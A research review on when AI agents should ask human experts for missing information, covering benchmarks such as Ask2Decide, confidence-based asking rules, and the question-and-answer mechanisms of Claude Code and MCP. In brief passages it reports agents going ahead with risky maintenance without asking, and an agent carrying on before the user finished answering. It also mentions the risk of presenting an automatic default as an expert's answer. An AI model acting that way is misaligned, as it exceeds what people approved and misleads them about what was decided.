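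The damage an error would do seems to have little influence on whether agents ask or go ahead. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) tested coding agents on 69 kinds of maintenance work, such as deleting old branches of code or restarting a service, and varied whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to shared, live systems. The agents went ahead in 65.5% of runs when the risk was contained and 64.0% when it was not. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, asked a question in 42% of runs when the risk was contained and 47% when it was not.

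The agents did ask more when the request didn't make clear which object they should change. Ji and colleagues point out that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question, such as "which branch do you mean?", whereas danger alone does not. Their explanation is reasonable, but it leaves out that the threshold for asking should depend on the risk. When harm could spread to live systems, the agent has reason to ask about doubts it would otherwise have ignored.

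### The step that fails

Deciding by cost takes several steps, and tests of the separate steps suggest that using confidence is not the main problem for models. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) had four models answer 1,000 factual questions, then repeated the questions with an option to decline. The models mostly declined the questions on which their confidence had been low. To check that confidence was the cause, the researchers altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing the activity towards the pattern typical of confident answers made the model decline less, and the opposite change made it decline more. When told to answer only above a given level of confidence, the models adjusted to that level.

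A model can therefore apply a threshold it is given, but working out the threshold from costs is harder. You et al. gave their seven models only the numbers, with no question to answer. The models could nearly always identify the charge for asking and tell which of two numbers was larger. But given their own accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the charge, they picked the better action only 58.5 to 69.0% of the time, when always asking or never asking would score 50%. When the researchers did the subtraction and gave the models both expected scores, they picked the better action 83.4 to 99.7% of the time.

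In a test on science questions with three of the models, putting these expected scores into the prompt alongside the real question lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 5.6 to 35.6 points under the original wording. Irrelevant text of the same length did much less harm, so the score information evidently interfered with answering.

An earlier paper, *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025), found a similar interference. In its quiz, a wrong answer lost a point, while a right answer or declining to answer scored zero. Models from 2024 should have declined every time but did so on only 6 to 42% of questions. When offered a gamble with the same payoffs and no question to answer, they declined 93 to 99% of the time.

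Wu and colleagues then used three separate calls to the model to answer the question, estimate the confidence, and compare the expected scores. On hard science questions, where a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 8, this raised the average score per question from −3.5 to −1.3. Listing the same steps in a single prompt made almost no difference. Newer models that reason at length may not need the separate calls, but the calls take few extra resources and produce a confidence figure that people can check.

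### Training on the score

You et al. also tried to correct the fault in three of their models, using three training methods that each rewarded or demonstrated the choice with the higher expected score. They measured the results by *regret*, the average number of points a model loses by making the worse choice. On new questions with similar charges, regret fell by 59 to 87%, from 0.10–0.13 points per question to 0.02–0.04.

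The trained models were also less consistent. An expert who is right 95% of the time and charges 0.15 points is worth 0.80 points on average, the same as a free expert who is right 80% of the time. A model that follows expected scores should treat the two offers alike. The researchers showed each model groups of three such equivalent offers. The models gave mixed responses to 5 to 10% of the groups before training and 11 to 31% after.

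A model can respond consistently to equivalent offers by ignoring their terms, so the mixed responses are less alarming than they sound. A version trained with the waiting charge held constant gave mixed responses to fewer than 1% of the groups of equivalent offers, but it also almost never changed its choice when the offer went from slightly worse than answering alone to slightly better. The fully trained models had started to respond to the terms, though not yet in the same way to equivalent ones. They had probably learned how particular figures and phrases relate to the better choice without learning to do the subtraction.

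Their results under new conditions support the same conclusion. Regret also fell for unfamiliar combinations of accuracy and charge within the training range. With waiting charges above that range, it fell for two models but rose for the smallest, SmolLM3. The Qwen model that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained did not have this problem on a new task, probably because it wrote out the calculation before deciding. A team that wants a model to make this decision itself should therefore train it to write out the calculation first.

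### Moving the decision outside the model

The external calculation did well in a direct comparison with the models' own choices. You et al. had eight small models answer 2,000 trivia questions, with the option of calling a larger model, Qwen3-32B, as the expert. The prompt stated that the expert was right 64% of the time. The researchers stored each model's own answer and the expert's answer, then compared the model's choice between the two with that of a simple rule, which asked the expert when the model's corrected confidence was below 64% minus the charge for asking. In some conditions, the charge was for answering alone instead, and the rule added it to the 64%.

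Averaged over 18 conditions, the rule scored 0.180 to 0.273 points more per question than the models did when they decided for themselves whether to ask. This is a large gain, since a perfect answer with no deductions is worth 1 point. The stored answers were the same in both cases, so all of the gain came from better decisions about when to ask.

However, a simpler rule that does not distinguish easy questions from hard ones did as well. It replaced the confidence on each question with the model's average accuracy on earlier questions, and it gained 0.185 to 0.276 points. If a model is right 40% of the time, the expert is worth asking when the charge is below 0.24. The rule therefore has the model consult the expert on every question at charges of 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and on none at 0.45 or more.

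The gain therefore shows that the models were bad at responding to costs, not that their confidence helps identify the questions on which they need an expert. One reason may be that the confidence scores were poor. Gemma 4 E4B's corrected confidence, for example, was 51.6% on every question. Another may be that the rule assumed the expert was right 64% of the time on every question, although questions that are hard for a small model are probably hard for a larger one too.

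The charges in the test also varied widely, from nothing to more than a correct answer was worth, which favours any rule that uses them. In many workplaces, the burden of interrupting an expert changes little from one task to the next, and only a few tasks contain a gap. The crude rule would then ask about every task or about none. To pick out the one request that depends on the meaning of "quick", an agent needs confidence that varies with the request.

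An external rule that relies on a model's stated confidence also carries over any overconfidence. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Wang, Zhou and colleagues gave models very hard exam questions worth 1 point each, with penalties of up to 100 points for a wrong answer and none for declining. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% confident, but the models still answered almost everything. When the researchers applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence, losses at high penalties fell greatly. GPT-5-nano's average score, scaled by the size of the penalty, rose from −0.69 to almost zero, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from −0.52 to −0.17. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for declining every question, because they had reported very high confidence in too many wrong answers.

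### Too many questions in a quiz, too few at work

Models ask so much here, whereas agents in open-ended work usually ask too little. One explanation is that You and colleagues listed the option to ask next to the four answers to every question. An agent in Trinh and colleagues' benchmark also has a tool for asking, but it isn't prompted at any particular step to choose between asking and continuing, so it first has to notice that it lacks information.

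Some evidence suggests that how often a model asks depends partly on its setup. In tests by Ji and colleagues, the same OpenAI model asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own program, Codex, but in only 10.5% in another program, OpenCode. They suspect that Codex makes asking a more obvious option by providing a dedicated tool for it, but they did not test this, and the two programs differ in other ways. When Ning and colleagues made phone agents list what they couldn't resolve before starting, the agents found far more of the gaps but also asked more unnecessary questions.

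But visibility can't be the whole explanation, because models used the option to decline far too little even when Wang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues offered it with every question. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) showed 22 models pictures in which something hid or blurred the object they had to name. Most models seldom chose the useful requests on the menu, such as asking the user to move whatever was in the way. Those that chose them more often were mainly less inclined to say "I don't know", and De Min and colleagues found no sign that they understood the problem better. In contrast, GPT-5.2 asked in 81 to 97% of attempts at the open-ended tasks of Pu and colleagues, depending on the type of task.

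Models' choices may also depend on what each option offers. Consulting an expert can still produce a correct answer, while declining gives up on one. A model that tried only to maximize its chance of a correct answer would ask too often and decline too rarely, which fits both sets of results. But it would also prefer a 95% expert to a 60% one, and the models in the study by You and colleagues barely distinguished between them.

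### Tests that could separate the explanations

The simplest way to test whether models ask too often because the option is visible would be to keep the questions, expert and charges used by You and colleagues and change only how the model can ask. Asking could be a numbered option with every question, a tool that the instructions mention once at the start of a long session, or something the instructions merely permit. If visibility drives over-asking, the rate of asking should fall from the first version to the third while the models' confidence stays the same. The trivia test partly did this by having models call the expert through a tool. Five of the eight models still asked on more than 5% of questions when doing so lost at least half a point. But the prompt for every question still described the expert and the charge, so asking was hardly less visible than it was as a numbered option.

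A second test would give the agent open-ended work and pause it before each important step to make it choose between acting and asking. The tasks would come in pairs, one with missing domain knowledge and one without. If questions increased equally in both, the pauses would only have made asking more prominent. If questions increased mainly in the tasks with missing knowledge, the agent must have been able to detect that something was missing and needed only a prompt to ask.

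Researchers could also replace the expert with one who is always wrong. A model that weighs the value of the expert's help would stop asking, while one that asks only because the option is there would continue. Researchers should run each of these tests with reasoning on and off, because the models in the quiz had to choose without reasoning first.

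## Whether experts' replies give the model what it needs

A well-timed question doesn't help if the reply leaves out the missing fact. Most experiments on asking, such as HiL-Bench, rule this out by using a simulated expert that has the exact answers and returns the missing fact when asked a good question. This makes the results easy to repeat, and any failure must be the agent's.

Critics object that people leave things out, misread questions, make mistakes and get tired. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) cites four comparisons in which simulated users were more cooperative and more alike in style than real ones, which made agents look more successful than they were. In PersonaCUABench, the simulated user also sometimes invented details. Still, real people have already helped agents a good deal. Human players' advice helped AHCE complete many hard Minecraft tasks,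 and ARIA learned from TikTok's own compliance staff. The dispute is therefore mainly about how much of experts' knowledge fails to reach the model and whether simulated experts hide that loss.

### How Ask2Decide works

The most direct evidence comes from Ask2Decide, a benchmark that Tang and colleagues released in November 2026. It has 43 planning tasks, such as routing vans, rostering nurses and scheduling a runway. The agent gets a short request and records that don't fully match the day's conditions. An *operator*, either a person or a program, has the missing facts in one-sentence notes. For example, vehicle 1 must be back at the depot by 10:00, although the records allow 11:40. The agent can ask questions, run an optimisation program and submit a plan. If the operator rejects the plan, the agent can revise it up to twice, but it is told that only the first plan counts towards its score.

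An optimisation program can find the best plan with or without any given fact, so the researchers can calculate what each fact is worth. A plan that breaks one of the day's constraints has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The *regret* of a fact is the loss that the safest plan can still incur when the agent doesn't know whether the fact holds:

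regret = the minimum, over all plans, of max(loss if the fact holds, loss if it doesn't).

In the example, the shortest routes that bring vehicle 1 back by 10:00 are about 35% longer than the shortest routes without that limit. An agent that doesn't ask can either obey the limit, which makes its routes about 35% longer than necessary if the limit doesn't apply, or ignore it and risk a plan that fails. The regret is therefore 0.353. The value of information is a similar measure, but it weights each outcome by its probability, while regret depends only on the worse one.

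A fact can look important even when not knowing it causes no regret. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800, but the best recipe stays the same, so learning the price wouldn't change the agent's choice.

To test whether agents can tell which facts are relevant, the researchers added *twins*, facts that resemble relevant ones but concern another object and don't change the best plan. For example, the twin of the 10:00 limit is that vehicle 2 must be back by 10:40. Of the 235 hidden facts, 131 are relevant and 95 are twins. An agent that asks about everything will learn the same share of each kind, while one that thinks about its plan should learn a larger share of the relevant facts.

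One rule makes the tasks harder than ordinary work. The operator answers only questions about a specific object, so the model learns nothing by asking "any other constraints?" A real dispatcher would probably answer that question by mentioning the truck that broke down this morning. The researchers needed the rule because a simulated operator might otherwise reveal all its notes at once.

### How people's replies differed from a simulation's

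Nineteen people played the operator in 79 sessions on 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the agent. None of them worked as dispatchers or nurses, so the researchers gave them the notes to read from. The app also showed them whether each plan would work, and an optional helper pointed to the note that a question was about.

Tang and colleagues compared their 321 replies with those of an ordinary simulated operator, which is a language model with the notes and the rules in its prompt. They also built a calibrated simulation that imitates the participants:

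| | People | Ordinary simulation | Calibrated simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters per reply | 24 | 35 | 25 |
| Facts per reply | 1.36 | 1.24 | 1.41 |
| Replies to a wrong plan that omit the correcting fact | 43% | 7% | 48% |
| Final plans that meet all constraints | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Final plans that are the best possible | 82% | 83% | 77% |

After a wrong plan, people often just said it was wrong or gave a hint. Yet the agent's final plans were about equally good with all three operators, perhaps partly because the agent had several chances to learn a fact. If it relied only on corrections, two independent ones would give it the missing fact 99.5% of the time from the ordinary simulation and 82% of the time from a person (1 − 0.43²). It could also ask about anything a terse rejection left unclear.

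Before any rejection, people were, if anything, more helpful operators than the ordinary simulation. The agent's first plan broke a constraint in 33% of sessions with people and 48% with the simulation. People disclosed slightly more facts per reply, which may explain part of the difference.

The critics are right that people omit corrections that a simulation would supply, but in this test the omissions did little harm to the final plan. However, the participants' task was made easier because they had the facts in writing and could see whether a plan was wrong. An engineer who has to recall the pit-stop limit may misremember it, and one who sees only a total of two quick stops may well approve a wrong count. Tang and colleagues measured how often the simulations gave wrong answers, but not how often the participants did. A session of at most 15 messages also can't show how a colleague answers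 after a day of questions.

The calibrated simulation, CalOp, is meant to keep the realism without recruiting people for every test. On each turn, the program randomly chooses whether to accept a plan, reject it, hint or give a correction, based on how often nine of the participants did each. A language model then picks the notes that the agent's message literally asks about, and a second call to the model writes the reply at a typical human length.

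CalOp's average distance from people, over 11 measures of style and content, was about half that of the ordinary simulation. Only 1.1% of its answers were wrong or invented. When a scripted agent asked it about every note in turn, the agent found the best plan on 21 of 22 tasks. On the other task, CalOp's answer mentioned a football match but left out that the person therefore couldn't attend, which a colleague might also leave unsaid.

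Switching simulations changed the scores less than one might expect from the 43% and 7%. With CalOp, DeepSeek failed on 16 of the 24 tasks with its first plan and 4 with its final plan, and it found the best plan on 20. With the ordinary simulation, those numbers were 14, 3 and 17. Each task was run only once, so these differences could easily be luck.

### Asking about the facts that matter

The larger losses came earlier, in what the agents asked. Tang and colleagues ran four models on all 43 tasks, with CalOp as the operator:

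| Model | Questions per task | First plan breaks a constraint | Final plan breaks a constraint | Relevant facts learned before the first plan | Twins learned before the first plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 42% | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 44% | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 44% | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 58% | 3% | 0% |

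When the same models had every fact from the start, they could mostly solve the problem, and only 5 to 28% of their first plans broke a constraint.

The three models that asked regularly learned only 5 to 11 percentage points more of the relevant facts than of the twins. On the 17 larger tasks in one group, this gap disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task there, and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins. If an agent can't tell which questions matter, asking more of them evidently doesn't solve the problem, and an expert who answers exactly what the agent asks can't make up for it.

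Tang and colleagues suggest that the program that scores the plans could also rank the candidate questions. This would reuse the first proposal's cost comparison, with an optimisation program in place of the model's own estimates. It should work well for van routes, where the agent can list every vehicle and deadline, but it would help little with missing knowledge that nobody has thought to list.

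The models fixed many of their smaller plans after those plans were rejected, and this was true even of GLM-5.3 Flash, which asked almost no questions. This supports trying first and asking later, as long as someone can reliably tell when a plan is wrong. On the 17 larger tasks, all four models' final plans were still poor.

### What a person's knowledge adds in everyday use

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 real Claude Code work sessions by some 235,000 people. Claude read each transcript and rated the person's expertise in the task on a five-point scale, based on how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and who tended to correct whom. By this definition, an accountant who has never used Python is an expert if they know exactly which reconciliation rules a script has to enforce.

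People with more expertise succeeded more often. Novice sessions reached *verified success* 15% of the time, compared with 28 to 33% for people rated intermediate or higher. Verified success means that Claude judged the session successful and found at least one hard sign of it, such as passing tests. Counting partial success, the figures were 77% for novices and 91 to 92% for the others.

The sessions that ran into trouble are the most relevant to whether a person can supply what an agent lacks. Among them, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else did so in 5 to 7%. Anthropic compared sessions matched on kind of work, estimated value, subject, month and the person's broad type of occupation, so differences in these don't explain the pattern.

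The study can't prove that the person's knowledge caused the success. Claude judged expertise from the same transcript that showed how the session went, and a smooth session may make anyone look more expert. The results also cover everything people typed, including their first instructions, so they don't show how much a reply to a question helps. They are consistent with AHCE's result that a knowledgeable person can help a stuck agent succeed.

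The gap between intermediate and expert users was modest, so when the leading specialist is busy, a competent colleague may be nearly as useful for general know-how. This doesn't apply to private facts such as the limit for a quick pit stop, which one engineer may know and a more senior one may not. A typical expert prompt also led to 12 actions by Claude, compared with 5 for a novice's, so a mistake in an expert's prompt could affect more work before anybody notices.

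### The question as a tool call

In agent software, a model usually asks a person a question through a *tool call*, the same kind of structured request it uses to run a search or open a file. Claude Code's tool for this is AskUserQuestion. According to Anthropic's guide for developers, each call contains one to four questions with two to four options each. Claude waits while the application displays the questions, the person picks an option or types an answer for each, and the application returns a record that pairs each question with its answer.

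Subagents, the helpers an agent starts for parts of a job, can't use the tool. A subagent that finds a gap in its knowledge has to guess or report the gap to the main agent, which can then ask an expert. Details may get lost on the way, so it makes sense for the main agent to keep work that is likely to need an expert.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Its *Elicitation* (2026) describes how the program behind a tool, the *server*, can request information in the middle of a job. The *client*, the application the person uses, shows the request as a form with a message explaining why the server needs the information and a simple list of fields for text, numbers, yes-or-no answers or choices. Servers must not use the form to request passwords or payment details, which people enter on a separate web page that the client can't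 read.

The two designs suit different gaps. With AskUserQuestion, the model must detect the gap. With MCP, the server's developer can decide in advance which values a job needs, much as the people who wrote MYCIN's rules did. A database server could offer a tool that counts quick pit stops and requires a limit in seconds. Whenever the agent called it without a limit, the server would request one, regardless of the agent's confidence in its three-second limit. This works only if someone foresees that "quick" needs a definition and the agent uses that tool instead of writing its own query.

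The Model Context Protocol (2026) release-candidate post explains that a server may ask a person a question only while it is handling a request, so every question results from something the person or their agent started. The Agent Client Protocol, a standard that links agents to editors, uses the same kind of form, but the agent sends it directly to the client.

### Saving the work and resuming it

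An expert may reply in ten seconds or next Tuesday. Claude Code can keep its process running and wait indefinitely, which is fine for a person at the keyboard. For longer waits, Anthropic's reference for *hooks*, small programs that run at set points in Claude's work, describes a way to save the session:

1. Claude calls AskUserQuestion, which triggers a hook.
2. The hook replies "defer". Claude Code ends the turn and keeps the unanswered question in the saved session.
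3. The developer's own application shows the question to a person and waits.
4. When the answer arrives, the application resumes the session, and the same call triggers the hook again.
5. The hook fills in the answer, and Claude continues from that point.

The session stays on disk for 30 days by default. The method works only when Claude runs without an interactive window and the question is the only tool call in the turn.

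In July 2026, MCP changed how a server requests information from a person. Previously, the server had to keep a connection open while waiting for the person's answer. Now it returns an unfinished result that lists the information it still needs (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The client collects the answers and calls the same tool again with them attached. The server can also include a token that records its progress, which the client sends back unchanged.

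The token can expire before an expert replies. It lasts 600 seconds by default in the official Python software, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*. If an engineer answers after a 15-minute meeting, the server will reject the answer and the client must start again. The same happens if the server restarts, unless the developer has set a lasting key. Developers can make the token last longer. For long jobs, the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog describes an extension called Tasks, in which the client checks on the job from time to time and can supply input later.

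Saving the session preserves what the agent knew, but the world may change while the agent waits. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, therefore has a rule for when a person must do something first, such as sign in to an account. When the person says they are ready, the agent must look at the original target again, because the reply doesn't prove that the sign-in worked. A database agent that resumes after a week should likewise check that the table of pit stops hasn't changed.

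### Choosing whom to ask and what to show them

Both systems send a question to the person using the application, who may not know the answer. Claude Code's hooks let a developer collect the answer through any interface, so the question could go to a colleague instead, but the developer has to write the rule for choosing that colleague.

The agent can decide whether to ask, and whom, by comparing the average time lost under each option. In the earlier example, a wrong count causes 20 minutes of rework, so acting on a guess at 60% confidence loses 8 minutes on average. Suppose the race engineer is right 95% of the time and loses 5 minutes to a question. With the expected rework, the total is 6 minutes. The marketing assistant who requested the count is right 70% of the time and loses 1 minute, for a total of 7, so the agent should ask the engineer. If the engineer is in a meeting and the interruption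 would take 8 minutes, the engineer's total rises to 9, and the assistant becomes the better choice. To use this rule, a team needs some record of who has been right about which subjects.

Security rules can block an expert's reply. If the user has signed in, the token in the official Python software fails when it comes back under another person's login. A colleague can still provide the answer, but the client has to send it on behalf of the original user. The team should then record who gave the answer, so that people know whom to consult if it turns out to be wrong.

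The expert also needs enough context to answer quickly. Model Context Protocol requires clients to show which server sent the request and recommends that they show what information is requested and why. Too much context can slow the expert down. AHCE's experts took much longer with the agent's log than with a written question. For the pit stops, two sentences would be enough: "The recorded times range from 22 to 49 seconds, so they seem to include driving through the pit lane. Below how many seconds is a stop quick?" An engineer who was about to answer "three" would see that none of the recorded times is that short.

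### Fixed options, open questions and groups

A list of options is quick to answer and leaves little doubt about what the reply means. This clarity can matter a great deal, as it did for two of the models in Pathak and Krishna's robot tests. Terse replies like those in Ask2Decide are also less of a problem when a single click is a complete answer.

But an agent can offer only the options it has thought of. If it offers limits of 2, 3 and 4 seconds and none of them is right, a busy person may pick the nearest one without objecting. Anthropic's guide recommends that applications add an "Other" choice for typed answers, which helps people who notice that the right answer is missing. For practical know-how, such as where to look for stone in Minecraft, an open question is usually the only sensible one.

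A form with a number field falls between the two. The person can enter any number, but the server can set a minimum and maximum that the client checks before sending the reply. With a minimum of 15 seconds, the form would reject an engineer's "3" and reveal that the agent and the engineer mean different intervals. The protocol also allows default values and recommends that clients pre-fill them. Defaults save typing, but the agent can't tell whether a person has confirmed the default or just clicked "Submit". Leaving the field empty would be safer for a fact that only the expert knows.

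Grouping questions reduces interruptions. If an interruption takes 4 minutes and each question adds 1 minute, four separate questions take 20 minutes, while a group of four takes 8. MCP servers can put several questions in one request. By default, the official Python client stops after ten rounds.

When a model asks many questions at once, the person may not have time to answer them all. In *Increase the timeout for Ask Questions*, a user of the coding tool Cursor complains that the agent sometimes asked up to ten questions at once and then carried on before the user could finish answering. Some of the answers required investigation, and the user lost the ones already typed.

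Answers can also change which question is worth asking next. In the Ask2Decide example, the 10:00 limit for vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 if the agent knows only the records, but 0.007 once it knows the other hidden facts. For a 25-minute limit on rides, the regret instead rises from zero to 0.141. An agent that sends all its questions at the start will therefore ask some that earlier answers would have made unnecessary, and may leave out others that matter. A reasonable compromise is to send independent questions together and hold back the rest.

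The official documentation for the two systems describes these formats but doesn't compare how well they work. Teams that ask often could compare them fairly easily by varying the format at random and recording how long people take to reply and how often they later correct the answer.

### When nobody answers

Under MCP, a person can *accept* a server's request and send an answer, *decline* it explicitly, or *cancel* by closing the form. The server might offer an alternative if the person declines, and can ask again later if they cancel. A person who declines may not know the answer, in which case the agent should try someone else.

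Silence is harder to interpret. Claude Code used to continue by itself if a question went unanswered for a while, but according to Anthropic's release notes, it no longer does so by default. *I investigated the automatic continuation setting (askUserQuestionTimeout)* (Tsukuboshi, 2026) explains how to turn this behaviour back on. After a chosen time, such as 60 seconds or five minutes, the program takes whichever option is currently selected. Tsukuboshi recommends a longer limit, or none, for work involving important decisions.

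When an expert doesn't reply, whether the agent should wait or continue depends on the situation. Waiting indefinitely can waste a night of work over a trivial question. Continuing automatically means acting on a guess, possibly one the agent would have considered too risky to make without asking. An agent that has to continue should start with work that doesn't depend on the answer, avoid steps it can't undo, and state its assumption prominently in its report. The report shouldn't present an automatic selection as the expert's answer.

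Sometimes the person doesn't know that the agent is waiting. Claude Code can trigger a notification when a background session needs input, but according to Anthropic's guide, it does so only while the screen that lists the agents is open. A team that leaves agents running overnight needs to send the agents' questions by email or chat as well.

### Where the reply goes and how long it lasts

Once the expert has answered, the reply can enter the agent's work in several places. Anthropic's hooks reference and the Anthropic documentation on instructions and memory cover most of them for Claude Code:

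| Where the reply goes | How it gets there | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool result | The answer to AskUserQuestion joins the conversation | The session, although a later summary of a long conversation may drop it |
| Note beside another tool's result | A hook adds the text whenever the agent uses that tool | As long as the hook is in place |
| Plan | Claude writes the answer into a plan file, which the person approves | Usually one task |
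| Standing instructions | Someone adds it to a CLAUDE.md file or a rules file | Until someone edits the file |
| Stored rule | The agent saves it in its memory, or in a store like ARIA's | Until something replaces or deletes it |

A tool result is enough for a fact that applies to one job, such as which season to count. A note beside a tool's result suits definitions that belong to particular data. For example, whenever the agent queries the pit-stop table, a hook could add "the engineers call a stop quick if it takes under 25 seconds in the pit lane". The agent would then have the definition when it's needed, even if it hadn't detected that it was missing.

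Standing instructions also apply to sessions that have nothing to do with pit stops, and each one is easier to overlook in a long file. Claude Code can limit a rule to certain folders, which helps keep it out of unrelated work.

When someone approves an action in Claude Code, the program can save that permission for the current session only, for that person's work on the project, for everyone on the project, or for all of that person's projects. After an expert answers a question, an agent could similarly ask how widely the answer applies: "Should I use 25 seconds for this report only, or whenever someone asks for quick stops?" The expert can reply in a few seconds, and the agent no longer has to guess.

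### Checking that the agent understood

The Model Context Protocol requires clients to let people review and change a form before they send it, which catches typing errors. But the review shows people only their own words, not how the agent will interpret them. The protocol's official Python software also ties each answer to the exact question the person saw. If a developer later rewords the question, the server prompts the person again instead of using the old answer.

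The best check is to have the agent apply the answer to real cases and show the expert the result. For the four sample pit stops, it could write: "With a limit of 25 seconds, the stop of 21.992 seconds is quick and the one of 28.482 seconds is not. Is that right?" An engineer who had meant 25 seconds for something else would probably notice the mistake. If the agent only repeated "you said 25 seconds", the engineer would say yes even if the agent had misunderstood. Specific cases also prompt experts to mention exceptions, as Feigenbaum found with specialists in the 1970s. The engineer might add that the slower stop was in the rain, so it counts as quick too.

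A plan can serve the same purpose if it states the limit and the column it applies to. The agent can also test this without the expert by computing the count with and without the reply. If the two counts are the same, either the reply made no difference to this task or the agent failed to use it, and the agent should find out which before it reports the count.

### Trials with working experts

Each study so far has measured part of the problem. AHCE timed experienced players, the ARIA test used staff who do the work every day but treated their decisions as correct, and Ask2Decide recorded what people left out but gave them the facts in writing. A trial could settle the dispute by timing experts and recording what they leave out when they answer from memory during their normal work.

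The researchers would take real tasks with gaps and establish the correct answers independently, for example from a panel of other specialists. They would randomly assign each task to a working expert, an ordinary simulated expert or a calibrated one, and use the same agent throughout. For every question, they would record whether the reply was correct, complete, wrong or missing, and whether the agent used it properly. They would also time each interruption, including those caused by unnecessary questions, from the notification until the expert was back at their own work.

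If final results and the ranking of agents were about the same with people and simulations, researchers could keep treating the expert as a function, at least for comparing agents. If people's replies were much worse, researchers could use the records to tell whether the cause was omission, misunderstanding, error or fatigue. Fatigue should make mistakes or refusals more frequent over the day. A follow-up question might remedy omission, a better form misunderstanding, and a second opinion error.

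Such a trial would have to be larger than Ask2Decide's, in which 19 participants gave 321 replies. Measuring an error rate of about 5% to within two percentage points takes roughly 450 replies, and more if a few experts give most of them. A company that already uses agents could collect enough replies in ordinary work, and its main expense would be paying specialists to check them.
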